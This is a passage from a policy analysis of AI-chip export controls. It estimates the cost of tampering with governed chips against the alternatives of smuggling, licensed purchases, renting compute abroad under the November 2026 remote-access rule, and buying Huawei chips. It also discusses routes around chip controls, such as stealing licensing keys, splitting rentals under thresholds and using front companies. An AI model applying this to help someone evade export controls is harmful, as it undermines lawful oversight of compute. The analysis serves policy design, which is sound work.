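The last column of the table shows why a design that requires expensive work on every chip is preferable to one that only makes the first success expensive. Raising F by $100 million adds $10,000 per chip if the attacker wants 10,000 chips, but only $1,000 if the attacker wants 100,000. Raising m by $10,000 adds $10,000 per chip in both cases. The largest attackers, who probably worry regulators most, can spread a fixed cost over the most chips.

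The attacker also pays F only once. If an attacker has spent $1 billion on a method and m, the cost of unlocking each additional chip, is $2,000, they will keep going even if the project as a whole was a mistake. If m is $20,000, the same attacker would do better to buy smuggled chips for as long as they are available at $45,000.

Petrie's off-switch is meant to raise m, because an attacker would have to disable most of its thousands of circuits. He suggests placing the transistors that check the licence right next to those the chip needs for ordinary work, so that any physical edit risks breaking the chip.

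Small risks add up quickly across thousands of edits. Suppose an attacker has to alter 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 circuits, and each edit independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the chip. About 61% of the chips would survive, and the losses alone would add $19,500 to the cost of each working $30,000 chip. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, fewer than 1% would survive, and the attacker would use up about $4.5 million worth of chips for each success.

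The design is still a proposal, and this arithmetic assumes that the attacker has no way around the individual circuits. If all the circuits shared a logical flaw, an attacker who found it could defeat them all at once, and m would drop back towards zero, so Petrie proposes mixing several circuit designs in each chip. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie proposes for each circuit leave enough room for protection against attacks that disturb the circuit or measure its power use.

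An attacker could also bypass the chips' protections by stealing the licensing authority's private key, then issuing valid licences for every chip without touching the hardware. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft would unlock only one batch. O'Gara and colleagues recommend varying the chip designs themselves, so that a successful method would work on only a fraction of all chips. An attacker who needed chips of five different designs might have to pay F five times. New generations of chips that fix the old flaws also force the attacker to start again every two years or so.

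A high m also helps less if an attacker can defeat the mechanism's rule by tampering with only a small share of the chips. Suppose the mechanism only limits how many chips may work together, and tampering costs $100,000 per chip, but 100 compromised chips are enough to join 10,000 into one cluster. Leaving F aside, the attacker pays $10 million, or $1,000 for each chip in the cluster. A usage licence that every chip checks for itself doesn't have this weakness, because unlocking 100 chips would give the attacker only 100 chips' worth of compute.

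## What does it cost to buy restricted chips through smugglers or under licence?

For a company in China, the most direct alternative to tampering is a smuggled chip. In early December 2026, resellers there were asking roughly $3 million for a server with eight B300s, the top chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). A year earlier, the same server cost less than $600,000. The invented example's smuggling price of $45,000 per H100e would have been about right in 2024 but is now much too low.

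### How many chips have reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, gives the fullest public estimate of the trade. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, so it excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

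Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at each of these two points and combined the results. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, went missing or went to China. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling.

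The result depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 25% is detected, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a note gives 10% to 60%. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived, the true total would be 600,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

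Two cases also make up 89% of the alleged total. About 141,000 H100e come from allegations about servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Another 111,000 come from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between zero and 50,000 of them reached China.

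For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It allowed for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumed that about 82% of chips go through these sellers and added the rest to the total. The median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

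CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved 103,000 H100e in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 159,000 for that year. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 to get a total of 452,000, about a third less than Epoch AI's. The estimates are closer when counted in chips instead of H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Each median falls within the other estimates' ranges, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's builds on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could affect all three.

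### What a smuggled chip costs

Three of Epoch AI's cases include a resale price. In one, a trader showed reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of about 2,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the manufacturer's price of those chips at about $50 million, a markup of 106%. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* also describes this case. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In the third, a Chinese appliance company ordered 2,400 chips for $120 million. The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reports that the order was for 300 complete servers with eight H100s each.

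The resale prices are almost the same, at $51,500, $47,900 and $50,000 per chip. The markups differ widely because the legal prices differ, at $25,000 per chip in the first case and $37,500 in the second. Epoch AI's values for two other H100 cases also come to $25,000 per chip, which looks like a standard price for a bare chip, while $37,500 may include a share of the server. If the $103 million also covered servers, the 106% markup is too high, and the 28% markup, about $10,400 per chip, is a better estimate of what smuggling added.

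Blackwell chips lowered the price of compute in China, though the price per chip changed less. In July 2025, a server with eight B200s sold there for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the US price, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 provides about 2.5 H100e, so a buyer paid less than $25,000 per H100e, half the price of the smuggled H100s.

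Prices then rose steeply. In the table below, the April 2026 figures come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, the June figures from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the October figures from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The table assumes that a B300 also counts as 2.5 H100e.

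| Date | Chip | Price in China per eight chips | Per chip | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | H100 | $383,000–412,000 | $47,900–51,500 | $47,900–51,500 |
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $52,500–61,000 | $21,000–24,500 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | $589,000 | $74,000 | $29,000 |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $125,000 | $50,000 |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $137,500 | $55,000 |
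| October 2026 | H200 | $900,000 | $112,500 | $112,500 |
| December 2026 | B300 | $3 million | $375,000 | $150,000 |

The conversion for the B300 is debatable. The Standard gives its speed on 4-bit numbers as 14,000 trillion operations a second. Under the export rules' formula, that is a TPP of 56,000, or 3.5 H100e, which would make the December price about $107,000 per H100e. But 4-bit arithmetic mainly helps with running finished models, so the higher price per H100e is more relevant to a company that wants to train models.

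The Standard also gives a US price of about $550,000 for a B300 server, or $68,750 per chip. If an attacker could buy governed B300s at that price and the next-best option were smuggled B300s without a mechanism, the break-even tampering cost would be $375,000 − $68,750 = $306,250 per chip. The same subtraction for a B200 in July 2025 gives about $17,500 to $20,400. The useful amount of tamper resistance would therefore have risen about fifteenfold in 17 months, even with no change in how hard the chips were to break. The December figure of $306,250 is an upper limit, because renting may be cheaper than smuggling and the calculation leaves out the cost of getting governed chips into China.

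The US price is uncertain too. Freedom Bunker cites listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million for similar servers, which would reduce the break-even to between $225,000 and $279,000.

Prices seem to have risen mainly because chips have become harder to get into China. The Standard's sources attribute the shortage in April to tighter US controls and the prosecution of a Super Micro co-founder the month before. In November, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, and Nvidia told its partners to stop sending servers to four South-East Asian countries. Outside China, unusually large numbers of used B300 systems have come up for sale and US rental rates have fallen, whereas a worldwide shortage would have raised prices there too.

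### What the price leaves out

The recent figures are mostly asking prices, which may be higher than what buyers pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October procurement result that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $65,000. The server price for that month comes to $112,500 per chip. Some of the difference is for the rest of the server, but a single listing is too little to estimate how much.

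Some sellers may not have the servers they advertise. The New York Post could not verify the online listings, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. But a Washington Post correspondent who went to Shenzhen got quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million, Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, which makes it easier for buyers to shop around.

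Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a buyer has to find someone else to repair them or accept the loss when they fail. Even a genuine seller may take several weeks to deliver, and six weeks is about 6% of the two-year useful life used in the earlier examples.

These problems raise the full cost of smuggling and therefore the break-even. Suppose failed deliveries waste a tenth of the buyer's money, and breakdowns and delays take away a tenth of the computing time on the chips that do arrive. The $375,000 chip then costs $375,000/(0.9 × 0.9), or about $463,000, for the computing time of one normal chip, and the break-even rises by $88,000. If buyers could bargain the asking price down by a fifth, the full cost would fall to about $370,000, so the discount could roughly offset the losses. Neither figure includes the expected cost of getting caught.

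### How much one buyer could get

A research group can probably find enough smuggled chips for its own work. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Traders told the New York Times in 2024 that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. The appliance company's 2,400 chips and the 4,800 in Epoch AI's other case were very large orders for this market, but neither would supply nearly enough chips for a frontier cluster.

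Recent prosecutions suggest that some channels are much larger. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. Those servers would provide about 29,000 H100e, using Epoch AI's ratio of compute to dollars for the whole case. At that rate, a single buyer who received everything could have assembled 100,000 H100e in about seven months.

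Most operations appear to be smaller. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million, according to GZERO Media. If each held eight B200s, the servers would total about 1,500 H100e.

Some evidence suggests that smuggled chips have reached a serious AI developer. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek relied on smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model. The article doesn't give the number of chips.

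Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e across all buyers. A company that bought a tenth of that amount each year would need 25 months to collect 100,000 H100e, and by then its first chips would be past their two useful years. It would also need to outbid the other buyers. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take 5,000 B300 servers, which would cost $15 billion at December 2026 prices, compared with $2.75 billion at The Standard's US price. An order that large would surely push the price up further.

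Supply has probably tightened since 2025. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock through his channels, to buy or to rent. A trader quoted by the New York Post expected existing supplies to run out within two or three months. If they are right, smugglers' prices can still be the benchmark for a buyer who wants a few hundred chips, but a buyer who wants 100,000 will need other routes, whatever price smugglers advertise.

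### Chips sold under licence

Some Chinese companies have also been able to buy older chips legally. In January 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits allow the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Blackwell. For each product, the maker cannot ship more to China and Macau than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. There is also a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

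Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the department approved nearly 900,000 chips in the six months to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. All the approved chips together would provide about a third more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

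Deliveries fell far short of approvals. Nvidia had planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that by May about ten companies had clearance but none had received any chips. It also reported that in July a Commerce official said there had been very few shipments. In November, CNA carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to rely less on American technology, had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

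On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason. Sales of these products to China were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

That revenue seems too low for the reported stockpile. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the stockpile figure may have been wrong.

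A reliable legal supply would greatly lower the break-even cost of tampering for companies allowed to use it. Suppose a licensed H200 costs $30,000 plus the 25% tariff, or $37,500 per H100e. A governed B300 at the US price costs $27,500 per H100e, so tampering would break even at $10,000 per H100e. That is $25,000 per B300, compared with $306,250 when smuggling is the next-best option. This assumes that nothing on the licensed chip restricts how the company uses it. The licence limits who may use the chip, so a military buyer who cannot get a licence still has to compare tampering with smuggling.

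A small allocation of licensed chips would not lower the benchmark. A company that wants 50,000 H100e and receives 10,000 licensed H200s would still pay as much as before to tamper with chips for the other 40,000.

Legal sales can also lower the price of smuggled chips by taking customers away from smugglers. Something like this seems to have happened in July 2025, when the United States said it would again allow sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI says that demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall, although it is unclear whether the market recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports. If the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, Beijing could release nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. That could make tamper resistance much less valuable, but only because Chinese developers would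 already have much of the compute that the export controls were meant to deny them.

### Smuggled chips with and without a mechanism

The chips priced above will work in China without tampering, even if they support Nvidia's location software, because the owner can leave that software off.

Future exported chips may have to include location tracking or a similar check. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require this, to a defence bill. If a chip stopped working when it failed the check, a buyer in China would have to pay for tampering as well as smuggling. The chip should therefore sell for less than an equally fast one without the check, and the discount would be a rough market estimate of what tampering costs.

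Smugglers might pay for the tampering themselves. A B300 that costs $68,750 in the United States sells for $375,000 in China, which leaves $306,250 to cover transport, middlemen, risk and profit. Suppose transport, middlemen and risk take $100,000 of that. If a workshop could unlock governed chips for $50,000 each, smugglers could pay for it and still make more than $156,000 per chip. At July 2025 prices, the price difference on a B200 was at most about $20,000, so a $50,000 unlock would have made the trade unprofitable unless buyers were willing to pay much more.

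## What does it cost to rent compute in another country?

A company that rents chips abroad doesn't have to smuggle them or have a workshop unlock them. Until November 2026 renting seemed legal, and by one estimate it gave Chinese companies access to more computing power than smugglers had brought into China. A new US rule restricts large rentals, so the rental price may no longer be the right benchmark for the largest buyers.

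### Why renting looked legal

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology, and someone who rents a chip receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the rules, had advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice "widely cited". In practice, the controls depended on where a chip went and who bought it. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, described chips in Johor, Malaysia, as being "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

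The law was less clear than that suggests. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether this covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. However, BIS did not ban ordinary commercial rentals, and data centres across South-East Asia kept serving Chinese customers.

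### What two years of rented compute costs

Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour. A chip that rents for $1 an hour costs $17,520 over two years of continuous use, or 17,520 hours. The $60,000 rental cost in the earlier invented example equals about $3.42 an hour.

Reports of Chinese companies' leases abroad don't include hourly rates, and these companies may pay more than other customers because the provider takes a legal risk. The prices in the table below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how the break-even tampering cost depends on the rent.

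Rent also covers electricity, space and staff, which a chip's owner pays for separately. Suppose these cost $7,500 per H100e over two years. A governed B300 bought at the US price of $27,500 per H100e then costs $35,000 per H100e in total.

| Assumed rent per H100e-hour | Same rent per B300-hour | Two-year cost per H100e | Break-even tampering cost per H100e | Break-even tampering cost per B300 |
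|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $5 | $35,040 | $40 | $100 |
| $3 | $7.50 | $52,560 | $17,560 | $43,900 |
| $4 | $10 | $70,080 | $35,080 | $87,700 |
| $6 | $15 | $105,120 | $70,120 | $175,300 |
| $9 | $22.50 | $157,680 | $122,680 | $306,700 |

At $2 an hour, renting costs about the same as owning a governed chip, so a company would have almost no reason to tamper even if tampering were free. At $9, renting costs about as much as buying a smuggled B300 at the December asking price. At any lower rent, a company that can rent as much as it needs has no reason to buy smuggled chips, so the break-even cost of tampering is lower than it would be if smuggling were the only alternative. Each extra dollar of hourly rent raises that break-even cost by $17,520 per H100e.

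Renting is especially attractive for short projects. At $4 an hour, three months of continuous use costs $8,760 per H100e. Someone who bought a chip for the same project would have to pay the full price up front and find a buyer for it afterwards. Providers of large clusters may insist on longer contracts, though, which would reduce this advantage.

### How much Chinese companies rent

*中国AI大迁徙* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1 million H100e, around 75% of it in South-East Asia. That is about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. The companies may have been using less than was available to them.

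The figure is plausible but looks high. If each H100e draws a kilowatt, including its share of the server, the 750,000 in South-East Asia would need 750 megawatts. Huxiu puts the operating computing load of all data centres in Johor, the region's main hub, at 900 megawatts in 2025, up from 10 megawatts in 2021. Those data centres also serve other customers. But companies have data centres elsewhere in the region, and they probably built more in 2026.

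Individual cases give a better idea of how much one company can rent. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, Huxiu reports. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for about 300 servers that their employer had rented. If each server had eight chips, that would be about 2,400 chips.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, planned to rent B300s in Indonesia for $150 million. At the table's rate of $10 per B300-hour, that would rent about 856 chips for two years, or 2,140 H100e. According to The Straits Times, a White House adviser said in summer 2026 that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

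ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to rent on a much larger scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also attributed much of Malaysia's data-centre growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The two smaller leases are each far short of the 100,000 H100s in a frontier cluster, but renting clearly gave Chinese developers more chips than the few hundred in a typical smuggled order.

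### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

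The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks would be enough. At $10 per B300-hour, Moonshot's $150 million lease would have been nearly four times the threshold.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

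Law firms differ on how to count compute towards the limit. WilmerHale adds up the compute that all restricted companies receive at the data centre, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises providers to track it for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s from the same data centre, they would exceed the limit together but not individually.

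Exporters also have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know about the prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A change of tenants can create a licence requirement even if the chips are already in place.

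BIS has combined this new control with a broad reading of the 2023 rule, maintaining that the words "for an entity" have always covered a data centre where a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of the total compute. If BIS is right, some leases that the parties thought were legal have been violations for up to three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

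Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this transition period. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may allow some large rentals to continue.

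The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The licence requirement lets BIS approve or refuse shipments of new chips to the region where Chinese companies do most of their renting.

The rule exempts recommender systems, which rank videos, products or posts for users. ByteDance could benefit, but only if the rented system does nothing else, and a system that generates new text, images or video does not qualify. Katten notes that the rule's preamble contradicts the exemption, because it suggests that providers serving recommender systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

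Regulators will find this exemption hard to check, because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. A reliable workload report could reveal such a change, so the exemption makes it more valuable to protect workload reporting against tampering.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

A company can still rent less than the threshold, which is enough for many experiments and for running finished models but much too little for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s, just under the limit, would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To rent 100,000 H100s in amounts that small, a company would need 133 separate data centres, and connecting them for a single training run would probably make them "linked". It would also have to rent less than half of each data centre's compute to avoid falling under the older rule as BIS reads it.

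The National Law Review points out that the new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say Chinese companies are exploring ways to rent in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. The insiders expect such arrangements to be risky and large enough clusters to be hard to find. The rule still applies in Europe, so hiding the real customer there would be a way to evade it.

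Non-American chips offer only a limited way around US export rules. BIS claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are. A data centre in Malaysia could install Huawei's chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them also risks violating the rules. Whether Huawei's chips would be worth renting depends on their price and performance.

Enforcement is difficult because the data centres, their tenants and their records are outside the United States. BIS can cut off a provider's supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to providers that want to expand but less so to those that already have enough. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA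 reported. This would help the authorities find large clusters, but wouldn't show who was renting them.

A court might also overturn part of the rule. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose all of it, because BIS had supported a bill to restrict remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS's power over shipments of new chips is better established than its power over services from chips already abroad. If a lawsuit removed only the restrictions on services, Chinese companies could keep renting existing clusters, but the licence requirements would still limit the supply of new ones.

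### Early effects

Some Chinese companies appear to have anticipated the rule. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people and did not establish how much capacity the companies obtained.

Since then, Moonshot has given up its $150 million lease in Indonesia, and lenders have frozen loans for some projects in South-East Asia, Huxiu reports. Bankers are also reconsidering a plan to finance chips that Singapore's Aolani Cloud would use to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba has warned investors that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

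These reports suggest the rule is already discouraging new deals. They say much less about compute that Chinese companies were renting before November, because those providers have until February to get a licence. There is no record yet of how BIS will decide applications or treat a provider that ignores the deadline.

The evidence of harm to Chinese models is weaker still. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is behind schedule and that the rule could push its release into 2027. Zhipu had planned to release it in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly explain why it was already late. The report's evidence on Moonshot is a worst-case forecast. A person familiar with the company's operations told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas compute, the time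 between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

If large rentals really become unavailable, the companies that depended on them will have to look elsewhere, which could push up the price of smuggled chips. The December asking price is consistent with this, but several restrictions tightened at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the rental rule.

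### What tenants give up

Renting chips, even legally, is not quite equivalent to owning them, because the provider knows who pays the bill, can log how many chips the tenant uses and for how long, and can cut off access. Encryption and confidential computing may hide the tenant's data and model, but the provider can still see that thousands of chips have been busy for two months. The law firm Katten now advises data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, which would make it easier for them to act on what they see.

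The risk of losing access raises the real cost of renting. Suppose a provider cuts off one training run in three, on average halfway through, and the tenant loses all the work on that run. For every three runs it starts, the tenant pays for two and a half and completes two. A rent of $4 an hour then works out at $5 per useful hour, and the break-even tampering cost rises by $17,520 per H100e. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after an interruption. Checkpoints would reduce the loss if the tenant stored them where the provider could not cut off access.

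The tenant also has to send its training data abroad and leave the finished model on someone else's machines, at least for a while. A company that trains mostly on public text may not mind, but a Chinese military laboratory almost certainly would. For that attacker, the benchmark is therefore the price of smuggled or Chinese-made chips, however cheap renting becomes.

Renting gets around a location check, but not a workload report, a usage licence or a limit on how many chips may work together. A regulator could also refuse to renew a licence unless the provider names its tenants. To avoid any of these controls, a tenant has to persuade the provider to tamper with the chips, or find a provider whose chips don't have that control.

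The November rule therefore matters most for chips that only check their location. For a company that can rent all the compute it needs at $4 an hour, tamper resistance is useful only up to about $35,000 per H100e. If the rule closed off large rentals and smuggled B300s at the December price became the next-best option, that limit would rise to about $122,500, less the cost of getting governed chips into China. For a company that needs only a few hundred H100s, it would stay at about $35,000.

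## How much does compute from Chinese chips cost?

A buyer that can get enough Chinese-made AI chips has no American location check, usage licence or workload report to defeat. It can also keep its data at home, which matters to buyers such as military laboratories that would never rent abroad. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, cost a little over 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400. Epoch AI's production figures imply that a 910C provides about 0.8 H100e, which makes the price $20,500 per H100e. A governed B300 costs $27,500 per H100e in the United States, so at these prices it would be the more expensive option even if tampering were free. This comparison doesn't account for how much useful work the 910C does or whether anyone can buy it.

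### Cost per effective FLOP

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation of the kind neural networks use. An effective FLOP, in this section, is one that the chip actually performs for the buyer's workload. Its cost is:

cost per effective FLOP = (purchase + power + hosting + engineering) ÷ (peak performance × utilisation × working time)

The purchase cost should include a share of the server and network. Reuters' prices are for a card that combines the processor with its memory, whereas smugglers quote prices for complete Nvidia servers. Epoch AI puts a B300 chip alone at roughly $40,000, while the US server price used earlier works out at $68,750 per chip.

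Electricity is a small part of the cost. If a card and its share of the server draw one kilowatt, two years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour cost $1,400. Doubling the power draw would add another $1,400, which is less than 4% of the price of Huawei's newest card. Hosting covers the building, cooling and technicians.

Engineering is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds more to the cost per card for small buyers. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers have to adapt their code to it. If that takes 200 engineers two years at $200,000 each a year, it costs $80 million. A buyer with 20,000 cards would pay $4,000 per card for this work, while a buyer with 2,000 would pay $40,000, more than the card itself costs.

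Peak performance depends on the number format. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, which the 910C does not support natively. A developer who trains in 8-bit therefore gets only about 0.4 H100e from each 910C, which doubles the list price per H100e to about $41,000.

Utilisation falls when a chip has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips, and it depends heavily on software. In one test that Epoch AI cites, changing the software on the same type of Nvidia rack raised each chip's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Working time is the number of hours the system runs, excluding breakdowns and maintenance.

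Huawei's two newest chips show why price per peak FLOP is misleading. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die and have the same peak performance, about half an H100e. Yet Reuters puts the 950PR at just over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) and the 950DT at 250,000 yuan ($37,255). The extra money mainly buys memory that can deliver data 2.5 times as fast.

### What a training run would cost

The 950DT is the version that Huawei designed for training. In the example below, each card costs $37,255, plus $10,000 for its share of the server and network, $7,500 for two years of power and hosting, and $4,000 for engineering. That totals $58,755 for half an H100e.

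The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* that Huawei was still testing its 950DT-based training systems in early December, so the utilisation figures in the table are assumptions. All the systems are assumed to run 90% of the time for two years, and the Nvidia chips to achieve 40% utilisation with no extra engineering. The third column gives the cost of matching the useful output of one H100e at 40% utilisation. The break-even is that cost minus $35,000, which is the cost of a governed B300 per H100e, including power and hosting.

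| System | Utilisation | Two-year cost per H100e of useful output | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Break-even tampering cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed B300, US price | 40% | $35,000 | $154 million | – |
| Ascend 910C, list price | 30% | $63,200 | $278 million | $28,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 40% | $117,500 | $518 million | $82,500 |
| Ascend 950DT | 30% | $156,700 | $690 million | $121,700 |
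| Ascend 950DT | 20% | $235,000 | $1,035 million | $200,000 |
| Smuggled H200, October asking price | 40% | $120,000 | $528 million | $85,000 |
| Smuggled B300, December asking price | 40% | $157,500 | $694 million | $122,500 |

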